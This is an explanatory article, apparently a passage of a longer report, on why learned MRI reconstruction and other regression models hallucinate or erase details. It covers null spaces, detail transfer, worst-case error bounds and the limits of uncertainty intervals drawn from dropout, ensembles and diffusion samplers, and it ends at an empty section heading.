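# Guaranteed uncertainty intervals as a safeguard against hallucination in regression models

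## What is a hallucination in a regression output?

A regression model predicts numbers rather than categories. It may predict a single number, such as the price of a house, or many at once, such as the brightness of every pixel in a greyscale image. Hospitals now use such models to turn short, incomplete MRI scans into full images. Most of what these images show is right, but occasionally one shows a nonexistent blood vessel or omits a real lesion, and the image looks as good there as everywhere else. Researchers call this hallucination, the same word used for a chatbot's invented facts. One proposed safeguard is to give each predicted number a range of values with a statistical guarantee, so that doctors or scientists can see which parts of the output they can trust.

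### Making an image from an incomplete scan

An MRI scanner records the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to an image. It collects these measurements one line at a time, and a computer converts the lines (together called k-space) into the image. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) explain in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that hardware limits fix the rate at which the scanner can collect lines, so the main way to shorten a scan is to collect fewer of them. A scan with fourfold acceleration collects a quarter of the lines.

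Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, write the measurement as

y = Ax + noise

where x is the true image, y is what the scanner recorded, and A is the forward model: the physical process that turns the object into measurements, skipped lines included. Reconstruction runs the other way, from y to an estimate x̂ of the image. When lines are missing, more than one image fits the same y, and the method has to choose among them with some prior idea of what images look like. Older methods take that idea from rules that people wrote by hand. Compressed sensing, for instance, prefers images that a small number of simple building blocks can describe. A learned method takes it from examples. Its developers collect pairs of measurements and correct images, (y₁, x₁), (y₂, x₂) and so on, and adjust the parameters θ of a neural network f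 until the total mismatch

Σ loss(f_θ(yᵢ), xᵢ)

is as small as they can make it.

The correct images are the ground truth, which people use to judge an output. MRI researchers often obtain it by scanning someone in full, keeping that image as the ground truth, and then deleting lines from the data. This ground truth is imperfect because a full scan also contains noise. In everyday use there is no ground truth, because the short scan is done to avoid the full one.

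Developers divide the cases that have a ground truth into groups. They train the model on one group and keep another, the test set, out of training to measure how well the model performs on new patients. The fastMRI brain data had 4,469 scans for training, 1,378 for validation (choosing between versions of a model), 558 for a public test, and 894 that the organisers held back for a competition. Guaranteed intervals need one more group of these cases, the calibration set. The model never trains on it, and developers use it to set the width of the intervals.

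A prediction interval is a range of values given in place of, or alongside, a single predicted number. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the model predicts 0.62 for a pixel, the interval might run from 0.55 to 0.70. Coverage is how often intervals contain the true value, such as 90% of the time. An interval from 0 to 1 at every pixel would have full coverage but be useless, so width matters just as much as coverage. An uncertainty map shows the width at each pixel, and a radiologist could look at it beside the scan.

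### What counts as a hallucination

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, reserve the word hallucination for content that the reconstruction procedure introduced or greatly amplified, that looks like meaningful structure rather than noise, and that differs from the true object without support from the measurement. In one of their examples, a model sharpened a blurred photograph of a face and added part of a pair of glasses. Every reconstruction differs from the ground truth somewhere, but noise, blur and ordinary numerical error don't add objects to the image. Noise appears as random speckle, blur softens edges and removes fine texture, and numerical error can leave a patch of tissue slightly too bright.

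That definition covers only what a model adds. Radiologists care just as much about what it removes, and *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) counts both inventing lesions and removing real ones as hallucination. This wider definition is better for judging a safeguard, since a missed tumour can do a patient more harm than an imaginary one. The two errors often occur together. A model that replaces a small lesion with healthy-looking tissue, for example, both removes the lesion and invents the tissue.

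Hallucination is harder to distinguish from blur when the output omits something. Haller and colleagues show a brain scan at roughly fivefold acceleration in which several small lesions have faded but not quite vanished, and a tired reader could miss them. It is a loss of quality when a lesion fades to a smear and a hallucination when crisp normal tissue replaces it, though many real cases will fall somewhere in between.

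Jin and colleagues also sort hallucinations by how they can be detected. Type I hallucinations are visible artefacts, such as unstable or impossible structures, which a viewer can often spot from the reconstruction alone. Type II hallucinations are plausible details that differ from the true object, and they can only be found by comparing the reconstruction with the ground truth. The paper's tests used photographs of faces and everyday objects, not scans, but the distinction applies to scans too. Type II hallucinations are more dangerous in a clinic because there is no ground truth to compare with.

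### Why the failure is hard to see

When an older MRI method has too little data, the image usually looks bad. Skipping lines of data and converting the rest directly produces aliasing, in which ghost copies of the anatomy fold across the picture. Parallel imaging uses several receiver coils to make up for the skipped lines, but it has a practical limit, and Heckel and colleagues note that noise can degrade the image significantly beyond it. Radiologists have decades of practice with bad scans, so they know to be careful when they see ghosts or heavy grain.

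Learned reconstruction can remove that cue. Siemens Healthineers sells one such tool, Deep Resolve Boost. Zeller, who works for the company, warns in *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* that the tool tends to smooth regions that would be very noisy with conventional methods. Zeller adds that this smoothness can mislead radiologists and technologists who trained on conventional images. The data behind those regions may be as poor as ever, even though the noise is no longer visible.

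The radiologist also tends to have no comparison image, because, as Haller and colleagues point out, an accelerated sequence typically replaces the conventional one. They suggest that a fabricated structure may be recognisable because it has a shape that no anatomy has, or because it appears on only one slice or in only one type of image. Because such signs can expose hallucinations and reports of them are scarce, they judge that hallucinations are probably rare at the two- to fourfold acceleration now common in hospitals. They also call the subject poorly investigated, and by their count only 27 of 93 published studies of commercial tools clearly contained a dedicated analysis of small lesions.

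A case from Bern is a problem for the slice-by-slice defence. *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-year-old man with hip pain whose hip was imaged twice in one examination, conventionally in 3 minutes 3 seconds and with Deep Resolve Boost in 2 minutes 3 seconds. The conventional images showed an intact hip. The accelerated ones showed cartilage peeling away from the head of the femur and a more diffuse cartilage defect. This damage appeared in at least eleven consecutive images, so a surgeon with only the accelerated scan would have seen a persistent and anatomically plausible defect. The Bern team treats the conventional images as ground truth, but the accelerated scan had finer resolution, which leaves a little doubt about which is correct. One case also cannot show how often this happens.

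Haller and colleagues show the reverse. A patient's standard scan showed probable micrometastases (tiny secondary tumours) in the brain. They seemed to have disappeared on a follow-up scan that used a commercial acceleration tool, but the next standard scan showed them again.

Group comparisons mostly measure how good the images look, so their results can be reassuring even when an image contains a hallucination. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* compared Deep Resolve with conventional MRI in 26 patients, who were scanned with both in late 2023. Four neuroradiologists, who did not know which method had produced which image, rated the quality of 113 pairs of sequences on a five-point scale. Ratings like these are good for detecting grain, streaks and anything else that looks wrong, but a plausible fabrication can get full marks unless someone checks the two images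 structure by structure.

### False vessels with high scores

Much of the best-documented evidence comes from the second fastMRI challenge, an open competition run by researchers at Facebook AI Research and New York University in 2020. Eight groups submitted 19 entries. In two tracks, the organisers removed lines from full brain scans to simulate fourfold and eightfold acceleration. A third track used fourfold acceleration and scanners from manufacturers absent from the training data. The organisers ranked entries by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how similar a reconstruction is to the ground truth and equals 1 when the two are identical. Six radiologists then compared the top three entries in each track with the ground truth, on 18 cases in total.

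Muckley and colleagues show hallucinations from all three tracks. At fourfold acceleration, one team's model added a false vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. At eightfold, another model added a bright line that resembled a cleft of cerebrospinal fluid and blurred the edges of a tumour in the same image. On the unfamiliar scanners, a third model added a false groove in the brain's surface, or perhaps a false large vessel. In other examples, a model made an abnormality look like a normal groove or vessel, which is the error that should worry radiologists most.

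The images with these hallucinations had high SSIM scores. This can happen because SSIM is an average over small windows of the image, and a small hallucination touches few of them. In an image of 320 by 320 pixels with windows of 7 by 7, for example, a false vessel 20 pixels long and 3 wide touches about 230 of the roughly 100,000 windows. If the score fell from 1 to 0 in every one of those, the average would drop by about 0.002, which is less than the 0.004 gap between the first and second teams in the fourfold track.

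In 16 of the 18 cases, the reconstruction with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' best rating. SSIM can therefore be useful for ranking whole models, but it can still miss a single false vessel that matters to a patient. The challenge gives examples of such vessels but not how often they occur, because the organisers knew of no automated way to detect them. Several radiologists also said that none of the images at eightfold acceleration or from the unfamiliar scanners would be acceptable. Some of these errors would therefore never have reached a clinic, though the false vessel at fourfold acceleration is harder to dismiss.

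### Better pictures, no better diagnosis

*Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI* (Van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference between an image that looks good and one that helps with diagnosis. The researchers took the scans of 1,535 patients from three Dutch hospitals and simulated fourfold and eightfold acceleration by removing lines of raw data. They reconstructed images from the remaining lines both with a neural network and by direct conversion. A second network, trained on full scans, then searched the images of 306 test patients for likely significant cancers. Its detection score is the area under part of a curve that plots the share of lesions found against false alarms per patient, and higher is better.

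| Image | SSIM | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | (reference) | 1.58 |
| Fourfold, direct conversion | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| Fourfold, neural network | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Eightfold, direct conversion | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Eightfold, neural network | 0.67 | 1.12 |

The neural network made poor data look much more like a full scan, but did not demonstrably restore the diagnostic information lost with the missing lines. SSIM was higher than with direct conversion, but the difference in detection between the two methods was not statistically significant at either acceleration. Detection was worse than on the full scan with both methods, so the table is not evidence that the network damaged the diagnosis. At fourfold acceleration the detector still flagged 84% of the patients with likely significant cancer, but the share of other patients it correctly cleared dropped from 75% to 54%.

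Hallucination accounts for an unknown part of this. Van Lohuizen and colleagues show one false lesion that appeared only after reconstruction and one real lesion that the detector no longer found. But the detector was not trained on reconstructed images, and some of its errors may come from that. A radiologist who reviewed 30 of the cases had low to moderate agreement with the detector about which reconstructions were inconsistent.

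Human readers may well cope better. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* (Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies and found that learned reconstruction shortened prostate scans while keeping or improving image quality, with no significant effect on clinical tasks such as biopsy decisions. It too found that AI models trained on conventional images might lose accuracy. Together with the case reports, these results suggest that harmful fabrications are uncommon at moderate acceleration. Their rarity also makes them harder to catch, because a radiologist who almost never sees one has little reason to look.

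### An enhanced photograph in the US Senate

The problem also occurs outside hospitals. In January 2026 US federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis, and an AI-enhanced version of one frame from the grainy footage spread online. According to the AFP report in The Peninsula, *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), Senator Dick Durbin displayed the image during a speech on the Senate floor. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* compared it with the source video and found that, in the enhanced image, one agent's head and hands were missing and a leg had blended into a gun on the ground. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, notes more generally that the invented flaws appear as crisp detail where the original was indistinct.

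The image reached a national legislature even though it showed a headless man, an obvious artefact. Its more plausible details are a worse problem because the original video is too blurry at that moment to confirm or refute them.

### The proposed safeguard

A more accurate model would help with all of these cases, but it could not remove every fabrication, because the measurement does not capture every detail of the object. The proposal examined here keeps the model as it is and attaches an interval to every number in the output. The calibration cases determine how wide the intervals must be for coverage to reach a chosen level. The hope is that the intervals will be narrow where the measurement determines the answer and wide where the model has filled a gap.

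Suppose a reconstruction shows a thin vessel with a brightness of 0.80 against tissue at 0.30. An interval from 0.25 to 0.85 along the vessel includes the tissue's brightness, so the radiologist would know that the vessel may not exist. An interval from 0.75 to 0.85 would give the radiologist reason to believe the vessel is real, and if it is not, the safeguard would make the error more convincing.

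## Why can a better model not remove every fabricated detail?

An accelerated scan is incomplete, so two different objects can produce the same measurement, and no single answer can be right for both. More training can improve the model's estimate of which object is more likely, but it cannot recover information the scanner never recorded.

### Two pixels and one measurement

Imagine an image with only two pixels, x = (x₁, x₂), and a scanner that records only their average. The forward model is then

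Ax = (x₁ + x₂)/2.

The object (5, 5) gives a measurement of 5, and so does (2, 8). No algorithm can tell them apart from the measurement alone.

The difference between the two objects is (−3, 3). Adding it to any image lowers one pixel by as much as it raises the other, so the average stays the same. The null space, or kernel, of A is the set of all changes v that leave the measurement unchanged, so that Av = 0. Here it consists of all multiples of (1, −1).

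Null spaces can be very large in practice. An image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 unknown values. An idealised MRI scanner with a single receiver coil takes 25,600 measurements at fourfold acceleration, which leaves 76,800 independent ways to change the image without changing the data. Hospital scanners have several coils that record overlapping information, so their null space is smaller.

Noise can hide a detail even when there is no null space. Suppose the two-pixel scanner also records a hundredth of the difference between the pixels, (x₂ − x₁)/100. This second reading is 0 for (5, 5) and 0.06 for (2, 8), so without noise the scanner could distinguish them. But if noise can shift the reading by up to 0.1 either way, a reading of 0.03 could have come from either object.

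Most images that agree with a measurement look nothing like a real object. The pair (−90, 100) also averages 5, but brightness can't be negative. The feasible set excludes such images and contains every realistic object that could have produced the measurement, allowing for noise. If any brightness from 0 to 10 is realistic, the feasible set for a measurement of 5 is the line of images from (0, 10) to (10, 0). If (5, 5) and (2, 8) are the only realistic objects, it contains just those two. A better model may identify realistic images more accurately, but when two realistic objects share a measurement, it still can't determine from that measurement which one produced it.

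### Errors that the measurement can expose

Part of a model's error is easy to check. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, split every image into a part that the measurement determines and a part that lies in the null space. Suppose the true object is (2, 8), the scanner records 5, and a model returns (7, 4). The split is then:

| | Whole image | Measured part | Null-space part |
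|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | (7, 4) | (5.5, 5.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| True object | (2, 8) | (5, 5) | (−3, 3) |
| Error | (5, −4) | (0.5, 0.5) | (4.5, −4.5) |

Anyone can find the error of 0.5 without knowing the true object, because the reconstruction averages 5.5 and the scanner recorded 5. Bhadra and colleagues call an image of such errors the measurement-space hallucination map. The error of 4.5 belongs to the null-space hallucination map. Computing that map requires the true object's null-space part, (−3, 3), which did not affect the measurement. A radiologist therefore cannot compute it for a new patient, although a developer can for test cases where the true object is known.

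A common remedy is to force the output to agree with the measurement. In the example, this means subtracting 0.5 from each pixel, which gives (6.5, 3.5). The average is now 5, but each pixel is still wrong by 4.5. *HalluGen* (2026), a paper on making artificial hallucinations for research, calls a hallucination intrinsic if it conflicts with the measurement and extrinsic if it is consistent with it. Checking the output against the measurement can catch only intrinsic hallucinations.

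The null-space map is zero wherever the reconstruction adds nothing in the null space, so the plain answer (5, 5) counts as free of null-space hallucination even though it misses a bright second pixel. Bhadra and colleagues wanted to isolate errors that come from a method's prior assumptions about what images look like, and (5, 5) relies on none.

They tested the maps on simulated MRI scans with threefold acceleration. They trained a U-Net, a neural network common in imaging, on 2,500 images of adult brains and compared it with two methods that need no training images. On 69 new images of adults, the U-Net did best in the regions where the maps showed structured errors, and in one example it recovered fine structure that the other two smoothed away. On 69 images of children with epilepsy, which came from different scanners, it added false structures and did worse in those regions than one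 of the untrained methods. A better model can fill in the null space more accurately, but only to the extent that new patients resemble those it trained on.

### How a detail ends up in the wrong image

In *The troublesome kernel* (2020; final version in *SIAM Review*, 2025), Gottschling, Antun and colleagues give a general account of how accuracy can cause hallucination. If a detail x_det, such as a lesion, lies in or near the null space of the scan operator A, the scan of a patient with the lesion, A(x + x_det), is almost the same as the scan of a patient without it, Ax, where x is the image without the lesion. A little noise can make the two scans identical. A model that correctly shows the lesion in the patient who has it will therefore also show it in the one who doesn't, which they call detail transfer.

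To demonstrate this transfer, they trained a network to recover a brain image from a simulated scan with fivefold acceleration, after drawing a Mickey Mouse and a thumb into the image. The network recovered the image well, but when they gave it a scan of the same brain without the Mickey Mouse, it drew the Mickey Mouse anyway. It didn't transfer the thumb. The theory accounts for the difference, since this kind of transfer can happen only with details that barely affect the measurements. Nobody would train a clinical model this way, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it operates in hospitals.

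A model that is very sensitive to small differences in the data can recover more detail, but it also magnifies noise. With the scanner that also records a hundredth of the difference between the two pixels, a model could return (5, 5) when that reading is 0 and (2, 8) when it is 0.06, and without noise it would be right both times. But the two outputs are √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24 apart, so the model magnifies a change in this reading about 70 times. Noise of 0.06 would be enough to make it invent or erase the bright pixel. Gottschling and colleagues prove that any method that accurately recovers two images whose difference barely shows in the data must be unstable, and that greater accuracy makes the instability worse. The proof also covers older methods such as compressed sensing.

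A model can also hallucinate despite having small errors on its training set. Gottschling and colleagues prove that, for any such model with a finite training set, there are infinitely many larger collections of images, each containing the training set, on which it hallucinates with high probability. They also prove that developers can compute a network that doesn't hallucinate on the collection of images it will be used on, if they have enough information about that collection. For medical scans, that would mean knowing in advance what any patient's scan might look like, even if the patient has a rare disease.

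### The smallest possible worst-case error

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, turn detail transfer into a precise definition. A model hallucinates a detail x_det of size η on a true object x if two conditions hold:

- The image with the false detail, x + x_det, is itself realistic.
- Given measurements of x, the model's output is within η of x + x_det and at least η away from x. This must hold for every noise pattern under consideration, and for at least one of them the output must include x + x_det exactly.

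If the truth is (2, 8) and the model returns (5, 5), the transferred detail is (3, −3). This detail erases the bright pixel, so the definition covers removal too.

They then prove that a transferred detail must be almost invisible in the measurements. Assume that the noise is always smaller than some level ε and that the model's output fits the measurement y to within the same level. The noiseless measurements of the true object and of the output are then both within ε of y, so they are within 2ε of each other:

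‖A(x + x_det) − Ax‖ ≤ 2ε.

For a linear forward model, like those in the examples here, this simplifies to ‖A x_det‖ ≤ 2ε. A model whose outputs fit the data therefore cannot produce a false tumour that would change the measurements by more than 2ε.

For details that are small enough to hide, there is a limit on how well any model can do. The diameter of a feasible set is the distance between its two most widely separated members. Iagaru and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Gottschling and others with the result that the worst-case error of any method is at least half the largest such diameter. The argument takes one line. If x and x′ could both have produced the measurement and the model returns x̂, then

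‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x′‖.

The two errors on the right add up to at least the distance on the left, so at least one of them is half that distance or more.

In the two-pixel example, suppose again that (5, 5) and (2, 8) are the only realistic objects. They are 4.24 apart, so every method has a worst-case error of at least 2.12. The midpoint, (3.5, 6.5), achieves this minimum, but it is not a realistic object. A model that returns only realistic images must return one of the two, and its error is 4.24 if it returns the wrong one. In a scan, the midpoint would look like a faint, blurred vessel, while a realistic image would show either a sharp vessel or none. If every brightness from 0 to 10 is realistic, the diameter is the distance from (0, 10) to (10, 0), about 14.14, and the minimum worst-case error rises to 7.07.

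Iagaru and colleagues compared this minimum with the errors of real models. For MRI, they replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, in brain images to make pairs with nearly identical measurements at eightfold acceleration. Across 1,686 pairs, the worst-case error of a U-Net was rarely as low as the minimum but of the same order of magnitude. A model that sharpens satellite images fourfold had errors close to the minimum, apparently because it tended to return something near the middle of the feasible set instead of a sharp image.

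### Answers that agree and are all wrong

When a model returns many reconstructions of the same scan, the features they share can still be wrong. Iagaru and colleagues prove that if all the reconstructions are realistic and fit the measurement, but differ from one another by less than half the diameter of the feasible set, then the model hallucinates on at least one possible object. For any one of the reconstructions, some member of the feasible set must be at least half a diameter away, while all the other reconstructions are closer. If that distant member is the truth, the reconstructions agree with each other and are all wrong. For example, a model that returns (5, 5) a hundred times is wrong every time if the truth is (2, 8).

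A related theorem covers models whose output barely changes when the measurement changes slightly. Developers often add noise to the training data to make a model stable in this way. Iagaru and colleagues show that this stability doesn't protect against hallucination, because the small change that the model learns to ignore may be the only trace of a lesion.

If both (5, 5) and (2, 8) are possible, an interval for the first pixel has to cover at least the range 2 to 5, and one for the second at least 5 to 8. If every brightness from 0 to 10 is possible for each pixel, both intervals have to cover that whole range. Such wide intervals give the user very little information because the scan provided very little. Without further information about which objects are realistic, narrower intervals would leave out values that could be true.

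### What it costs to look real

Developers usually want reconstructions that look like real images, which also increases the error. Suppose (5, 5) and (2, 8) are equally common. A model that always returns the midpoint has a squared error of 4.5 every time. A model that picks one of the two at random always returns a realistic image, but its squared error is 0 half the time and 18 the other half, which averages to 9, twice the error of the midpoint.

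Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a related result for a different measure, called entropy power. Entropy, h, is a measure of how spread out a random quantity is. For an image with d pixels, entropy power is

U = e^(2h/d) / (2πe).

For a single number with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, U is the variance. Cohen and colleagues define the inherent uncertainty of a problem as the entropy power of the true image once the measurement is known. This uncertainty remains however good the model is. The entropy power of the model's error, x̂ − x, also with the measurement known, can never be below the inherent uncertainty, and its lowest achievable value increases as the outputs become more realistic. For perfectly realistic outputs, that lowest value is at least twice the inherent uncertainty.

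One of the paper's examples shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the true value comes from a bell curve with variance 1 and the scanner adds noise that also has variance 1. Once the measurement is known, the true value still has a variance of 0.5. A model that returns the average of the possible values therefore has an error with variance 0.5. But it always returns the same number for a given measurement, while the true values behind that measurement vary. To match that variation, the model has to return a random value that also has a variance of 0.5. Its error is then the difference between two independent random values, so their variances add up to 1.

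Realism here means that, for each measurement, the model's outputs have the same probabilities as the true objects, which is a much stricter test than whether a radiologist finds an image convincing. Uncertainty here means the spread of the errors, so the factor of two doesn't mean twice as many false vessels or intervals twice as wide. Cohen and colleagues treat greater uncertainty as more hallucination, but random variation in harmless texture would also increase uncertainty. And a model that gave every possible object the right probability would be very useful to a doctor who could run it many times, even though each image would have a larger error.

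In their experiments, they enlarged low-resolution photographs fourfold with a range of methods and filled in missing regions with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. No method combined high perceptual quality with low uncertainty. Entropy is hard to estimate for whole images, so the main comparisons used an upper bound on it and support the theorem only indirectly.

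### How much depends on what is realistic

All the results about feasible sets depend on which objects count as realistic. A large null space does little harm if realistic objects rarely differ by something in it. For example, Iagaru and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12, reducing 784 numbers to 144, and trained a network to restore the originals. Without added noise, the network produced no hallucinations in the first 100 test images, according to a visual check. It also restored the digits 1, 3 and 4, which the researchers had left out of its training.

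This worked because no two digits in the dataset had exactly the same shrunken version. The researchers then trained the same type of network with noise comparable to the difference between the most similar shrunken images. It began to hallucinate, and did so more often when they doubled the noise. In one case it turned a 4 into a 9. A better model can therefore remove many fabrications if the objects are as regular as handwritten digits and the measurements are clean. A realistic brain is much harder to define, because disease can change anatomy in ways that no dataset fully covers.

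The lower bound also concerns the worst case. If only one patient in a million looked like (2, 8) and all the others looked like (5, 5), a model that always returned (5, 5) would almost never be wrong, but its worst-case error would be unchanged. An interval from 4.9 to 5.1 would contain the true value almost every time. Intervals can therefore reach 90% or even 99% coverage while missing the true value for the rare patient the theorem is about. Gottschling and colleagues show that hallucinations, where they occur, persist over a range of nearby measurements, so they are not isolated accidents, but this result doesn't establish how often they occur in real patients.

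Feasible sets are also hard to estimate. Iagaru and colleagues propose searching a dataset for different images that could have produced the same measurement, then calculating how far apart they are. This gives a lower bound on the feasible set's diameter, which converges on the true value with enough representative data. They cut the satellite images into more than 160,000 small patches and found many matches. For MRI, they searched more than 16,500 brain slices from the fastMRI dataset at eightfold acceleration and found no usable pairs, because even the most similar measurements differed by more than they could attribute to noise. This doesn't show that MRI is safe from detail transfer, because two whole brains can differ in many visible ways and either could still contain a small lesion that the measurement doesn't reveal.

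### Pasting a detail into a scan

The search found no suitable pairs of brain images, so Iagaru and colleagues made their own. Their detail-pasting test lets a user check a specific suspicion, such as whether the model could have missed a cyst. It requires no ground truth for the patient, no calibration set and no coverage guarantee.

The user first checks that the reconstruction looks realistic and fits the measurement. They then take the detail from another image, place it where they suspect a problem, and keep only the part of the change that lies in the null space. They add that part to the reconstruction and blend the edges. The new image fits the measurement about as well as the original reconstruction. If it looks realistic and clearly shows the detail, the user cannot rule the detail out from the scan. If the detail has become unrecognisable, the measurements would have registered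 it, and the user can trust the reconstruction about that detail.

Suppose the model returns (5, 5) and the user wonders whether it missed a bright spot that adds 6 to the second pixel. The null-space part of this change, (0, 6), is (−3, 3). Adding that to the reconstruction gives (2, 8), which is realistic, so the bright spot remains possible. If the user instead wonders whether both pixels should be brighter by 4, the null-space part of (4, 4) is (0, 0), so the measurement rules that change out. The user can also test for invented structure by pasting a plain region over a suspicious detail.

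In MRI at eightfold acceleration, Iagaru and colleagues could add or remove blood vessels and add a cyst near the pineal gland, and the results still looked realistic. When they simulated scans of these altered brains, the U-Net's reconstructions didn't show the changes, so it would have erased the cyst in a patient who really had it. A larger mass clearly changed the measurements, so its null-space part looked quite different from the original mass, though they were unsure whether the result could still pass for a real abnormality. In the satellite images, they could not tell from the test whether some buildings were in good repair, but they could confirm that a group of houses was real, because trying to remove them only blurred them.

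These MRI tests used simulated data from a single coil and accelerated the scan eightfold, which is more than hospitals commonly do. With several coils and a slower scan, fewer details could be missed. The test also requires a known, linear forward model and a user who thinks to ask about the right detail. It gives no probabilities, so a radiologist could learn that a cyst might be hidden in the scan but not whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten million.

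## Why is the model's own estimate of its uncertainty not enough?

Many models can estimate their own error along with each image. A user such as a radiologist could read this estimate directly as an interval, with no calibration set, instead of testing one suspected detail at a time. In tests, some of these intervals contain the true value about as often as they should, but others almost never do, and a user can't tell which are reliable by looking at them.

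### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose again that (5, 5) and (2, 8) are the only realistic objects and are equally common. Even someone who knew these proportions exactly would minimize their expected squared error by guessing 6.5 for the second pixel, which is wrong by 1.5 every time. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even with perfect knowledge of the data distribution. More training cases don't reduce it, but a longer scan could.

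A real model has to learn the proportions from examples. If it trained on 20 such objects and 14 of them happened to be (5, 5), its guess would be 5.9. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic. It comes from limited knowledge and shrinks with more data or a better model. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) traces it to several sources, including random choices during training, which cases happened to be in the training set, systematic errors that every training run repeats, and distribution shift. An interval needs to allow for all of these, and for aleatoric uncertainty, to have the right coverage.

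### A predicted variance or error size

The cheapest estimate is an extra output from the network. For each pixel, the network gives a guess x̂ and a variance v, and training minimises

log v + (x − x̂)²/v.

The first term penalises large variances everywhere, and the second penalises a small variance where the error is large. Their total is lowest when v equals the average squared error, which is 1.5² = 2.25 for the second pixel. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90% interval then runs from about 4.0 to 9.0. This interval contains both possible brightness values, but the curve peaks at 6.5, which is neither of them.

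Alternatively, the extra output r can predict the size of the error directly, by minimising

(r − |x − x̂|)².

*Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes both methods and their limits. Both give intervals that extend equally far above and below the guess. If a model may have erased a bright vessel, the true value could be much higher than the guess but not much lower, so the lower half of the interval is wasted. Both also learn from errors on the training cases, which tend to be smaller than errors on new patients because the network has partly memorised its training set. Developers can avoid this by training the error-size output on separate cases, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that they can't do the same for the Gaussian variance.

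These estimates reflect both ambiguity in the measurement and some of the model's systematic error. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the prediction is always off by 2, the learned variance is 1 + 2² = 5. The interval should be wider in this case, but Jiménez and colleagues point out that the usual method labels all of this variance as aleatoric. A developer might then conclude that more data would not help. Neither estimate can be fitted to a lesion type that was absent from training, so the predicted interval there may be as narrow as for healthy tissue.

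### Disagreement between models

Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's internal units at each training step. Developers normally leave all the units on after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they keep switching random units off, run the same scan through the network many times, and use the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that this method is simple and needs only one trained network.

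However, the spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which is a setting. Suppose a unit contributes 1 to a pixel's brightness, in a network that scales up the remaining units to keep the average the same. The standard deviation of its contribution is 0.33 at a dropout rate of 10% and 1 at 50%, although the scan hasn't changed. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for optical pulse sensors, cautions about this sensitivity. It also reports a hypothesis that dropout explores variations on a single solution, while separately trained networks can reach quite different ones.

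An ensemble is a set of such separately trained networks. They usually learn from the same data but start from different random values. If each network k gives a guess x̂ₖ and a variance vₖ, the combined variance is

average of the vₖ + variance of the x̂ₖ.

Suppose two networks predict 0.60 and 0.64 for a pixel, each with a variance of 0.0009. The total variance is 0.0013, the sum of the average variance (0.0009) and the variance between the two predictions (0.0004). Developers commonly read the first part as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic.

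But the second part measures only how much the networks disagree. If every patient in the training set had healthy tissue near the pineal gland, ten networks trained on that set could all learn to put healthy tissue there. If a new patient had a cyst that barely showed on the scan, all ten would erase it, and the variance between them would be close to zero. Different starting values don't help, because the error comes from their shared training set. The networks also share a design, and *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) concludes that their spread leaves out any error caused by that design.

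Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this on a problem with a known answer. The true curve oscillates rapidly on the left with almost no noise and is smooth but noisy on the right. An ensemble of ten networks failed to recover the oscillations, yet the networks agreed closely there, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low where the predictions were most clearly wrong. The researchers then drew 20 new training sets and trained ten networks on each. These 200 networks varied more than the ensemble's estimate had indicated, because the original ten were all trained on the same data. Training each network on a random resample of one dataset still gave too small an estimate. The researchers recommend treating all such epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

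### Repeated samples from a diffusion model

When developers use a diffusion model to reconstruct an image, they steer each noise-removal step towards agreement with the measurement. Different starting noise produces a different image, and the central 90% of a pixel's values across these images can serve as its uncertainty interval.

In principle, the posterior is the best of the estimates described here. It is the probability of each possible true image given the measurement. In the two-pixel example, (5, 5) and (2, 8) each have probability one half. Samples from the posterior would show both images in the right proportions, and that the second pixel is bright only when the first is dim. Intervals built from the exact posterior have the right coverage on average.

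In practice the samples are approximate. At each step, the sampler should calculate how well the measurement fits every clean image that the current noisy one could become. That takes too long, so one popular method checks only the average of those images. If the noisy image could become (2, 2) or (8, 8), the average is (5, 5), which fits a reading of 5 although neither image does. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) shows that such shortcuts make the spread too small or too large partway through sampling. The sampler can then produce the alternatives in the wrong proportions, or hallucinate an image that the measurement rules out. This can happen with a linear forward model, and even when the measurement leaves only one cluster of plausible answers.

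The samples also depend on what the model learned about realistic images. If it never learned that cysts occur, a thousand samples may contain none.

### Accurate images with useless intervals

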